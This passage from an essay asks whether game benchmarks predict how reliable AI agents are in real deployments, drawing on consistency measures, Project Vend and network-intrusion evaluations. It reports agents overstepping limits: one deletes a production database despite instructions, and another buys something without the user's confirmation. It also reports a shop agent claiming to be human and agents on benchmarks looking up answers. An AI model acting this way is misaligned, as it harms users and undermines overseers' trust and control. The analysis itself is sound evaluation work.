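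In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. They therefore do not believe a straight-line projection, which they note would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years.

Outcome consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An earlier range of 30% to 75% came from a faulty formula that scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 0.625 × (1 − consistency). Subtracting half that share from the accuracy gives pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed.

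| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Two runs disagree | Both runs succeed | Both succeed if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 9% | 75% | 64% |
| Least consistent | 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 36% | 25% |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 13% | 10% | 3% |

The least accurate agent is among the more consistent ones because it usually fails. Two runs of the most accurate agent give the same result on about nine tasks in ten, so it mostly fails the same tasks each time, and a company could find those tasks by testing.

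The agent's own confidence would be little help in finding the tasks it fails. Given one task it had solved and one it had failed, the most accurate agent reported higher confidence on the solved task only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best agent on this measure scored 75%. Many newer models estimate their overall success rate well but cannot tell which tasks they will get wrong.

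Rewording the instructions hurt some agents much more than broken tools did. Changes to the prompt also strongly affected results in chess and Diplomacy. Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

Other findings weaken the case for predicting reliability from games. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, and an agent's scores could differ substantially between the two. Both benchmarks use office-like tasks done with software tools, so they resemble each other far more than either resembles chess. If reliability on one does not predict reliability on the other, a chess result is a weak basis for predicting either.

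Rabanser and colleagues also describe failures in real use. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The team argues that its measures could have revealed each weakness before release. The claim is plausible, particularly for tests of whether an agent asks before spending money, but it was made in hindsight.

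### A real shop

Anthropic's Project Vend allows a more direct comparison between a game and a job, because Andon Labs, the company that built Vending-Bench, helped to run it. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, managing the stock and setting the prices. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a heavy loss.

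The simulation results correctly predicted that a model would struggle to run a real shop, but they didn't reveal one of the main reasons. Agents in the original Vending-Bench mostly broke down after misreading a delivery. A formula determined what the simulated customers bought, so they couldn't ask for discounts. Customers in the real shop constantly asked for discounts, and the model gave in. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the model was trained to be helpful and so treated customers as a friend would.

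For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also changed the tools and procedures:

| Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The stock system always shows what the shop paid | Fewer weeks at a loss, together with the other changes |
| Low quotes and optimistic delivery dates | The agent must research both before it answers | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
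| Customers who might not pay | Payment links let the agent collect money before ordering | Less exposure to dishonest customers |
| Too many discounts and gifts | A second agent acts as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many gifts, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
| One agent doing every job | A separate agent designs and orders merchandise | Many of the new products made a profit |

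Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes. Like a checklist for a new employee, they made the agent look up a price before quoting one.

The chief executive agent helped much less. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. The copy of Gemini that reviewed Gemini's play in Pokémon also shared blind spots with the copy that was playing.

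The agents also remained easy to mislead. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business.

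During Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the prompts over the same period, and staff gradually tired of pressing for discounts. Because this was not a controlled experiment, we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the improvement. When Anthropic handed the shop over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, they found new ways to get things for free.

By April 2026, Anthropic had published three reports on experiments in which Claude did business with real money and goods, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). The series began with the refrigerator and moved on to a marketplace. Newer models still have trouble running real businesses. Every company in Andon Labs' late-2026 test lost money at first.

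### Long tasks that agents now complete

The strongest evidence against the argument from games is that agents now finish long and difficult work, as METR's twelve-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Agents have also improved quickly in Anthropic's robotics experiments. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not by itself carry out a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.7 did every task that the human participants had completed, without help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

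In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network, called Zero Energy, has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes.

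Earlier results on an easier network were much less consistent. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If every step were equally hard and independent, these rates would correspond to 96.3% and 98.4% success per step, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the completion rate.

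Game ratings would not have predicted the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Zero Energy network, where one model always succeeded and the other always failed. Astra's lead in the ten-game ranking by Google DeepMind and Kaggle implies that it would win about 63% of their matches. A modest difference in ability can produce such a gap when a task has a high threshold for success.

The result is limited evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can repeat one task, but it might fail on other networks. Thesis9 adds that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Without defenders, the model lost only time when an attempt failed, whereas a single bad move can lose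 a chess game.

Even so, the Zero Energy runs show that a language model can stay on course through a long task. An agent that is erratic at one activity can be very dependable at another.

### Why tools and tests make such a difference

Much of the difference lies in how quickly an agent finds out that it has made a mistake. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. An agent attacking a network learns at once whether a password works. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions and gets each one right 95% of the time. If a test catches some of the mistakes and the agent always repairs those, its chance of finishing with no mistakes left is:

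| Share of mistakes caught | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

The agent's own error rate is the same in every row. A model that seems very unreliable without tests can therefore be reliable with them, and results from a game played without tools will understate how reliable it can be.

A good test also makes repeated attempts useful. An agent with a 60% chance of solving a problem has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. If a test can identify the correct solution, the user's chance of getting it is close to that 97%. Without a test, the user has to pick an attempt, and the chance that it is correct is still about 60%.

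Getting more suggestions from copies of the same model is a poor substitute for testing its output. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at low reasoning effort propose chess moves and another copy at medium effort choose among them. The extra proposals made little difference, with three proposers doing slightly better than the medium-effort model alone and five slightly worse. Checking moves against the rules, by contrast, removes all illegal moves.

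Training on a task can also make a model more reliable at it. Models trained specially for chess and Go play far better than the models they started from. Training works best when a program can score each answer, as a chess engine can score a move or a test suite can score code. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have already trained models for some parts of reliability, because calibration and safety have improved much more than consistency. They cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

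Those who doubt that agents are ready for business can reply that negotiation and management often lack such tests. When the shop agents agreed to the onion contract, no program returned an error, and only an employee who happened to know the law prevented the mistake. An overly generous refund also goes through without an error. A negotiator may learn months later that the other side was bluffing, or never learn it. In Diplomacy, too, players see whether a promise was sincere only after the orders take effect.

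This reply is right about many business decisions, but not all. In Project Vend, showing the agent the purchase price let it check the rule "do not sell at a loss" before every sale. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, and software could catch many of them by comparing a refund with the original payment. But no such comparison can establish whether a customer's story is true or whether a supplier will still be honest next year.

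A game's relevance to a job depends on whether the two provide similar feedback. Chess without tools is a poor model of programming, where an agent can check its work against many tests. Diplomacy and the simulated shop in Vending-Bench are closer to purchasing or negotiation, because the other side may lie and the consequences come late. But a simulation can still leave out the pressure that matters most, as Vending-Bench did by leaving out customers who haggle.

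### What a game test should report

Games still have an advantage over fixed sets of questions because agents cannot look up the answers. When Princeton University's team audited its GAIA tests, it found many cases in which agents had gone straight to websites that host the answers. A chess game or a simulated year of trading is different every time. But game tests must report more than an average score or a rating to be useful for deployment decisions.

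A game evaluation should include repeated runs from the same starting point and report the result of each. If an agent never fails in *n* runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time therefore takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that unattended, high-stakes work requires a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, so 3,000 runs would cost about $2.4 million. Cheaper games could supply that many runs, but they would test a narrower task.

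A report should describe what happened in the worst runs as well as score them. A failure that occurs in one run in twenty has only a 23% chance of appearing in a set of five runs, and a 79% chance in a set of thirty. The severity of a failure also matters. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still score highly. For a shop, the report could state the largest loss from a single decision and whether the agent noticed it.

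Reporting an agent's errors at each step would help a company decide where to put human supervision. If the agent usually fails in its first few decisions, a person can check only those. If failures become more common after a hundred steps, the company can divide the work into shorter jobs. The report should also show how many runs were still going at each step and how often the agent recovered from an error, because an error count alone doesn't distinguish errors the agent corrected from errors that lost the game.

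Finally, testers should run the same game without tools, with a program that checks the rules, and with the tools the deployed agent would have. Comparing the first two results separates bad decisions from invalid replies, and the third is closest to actual use. For a purchasing agent, the third version might include past invoices, a spending limit and suppliers that sometimes lie. Testers could then count how many of the agent's mistakes the tools caught and how many the company would need a person to catch.
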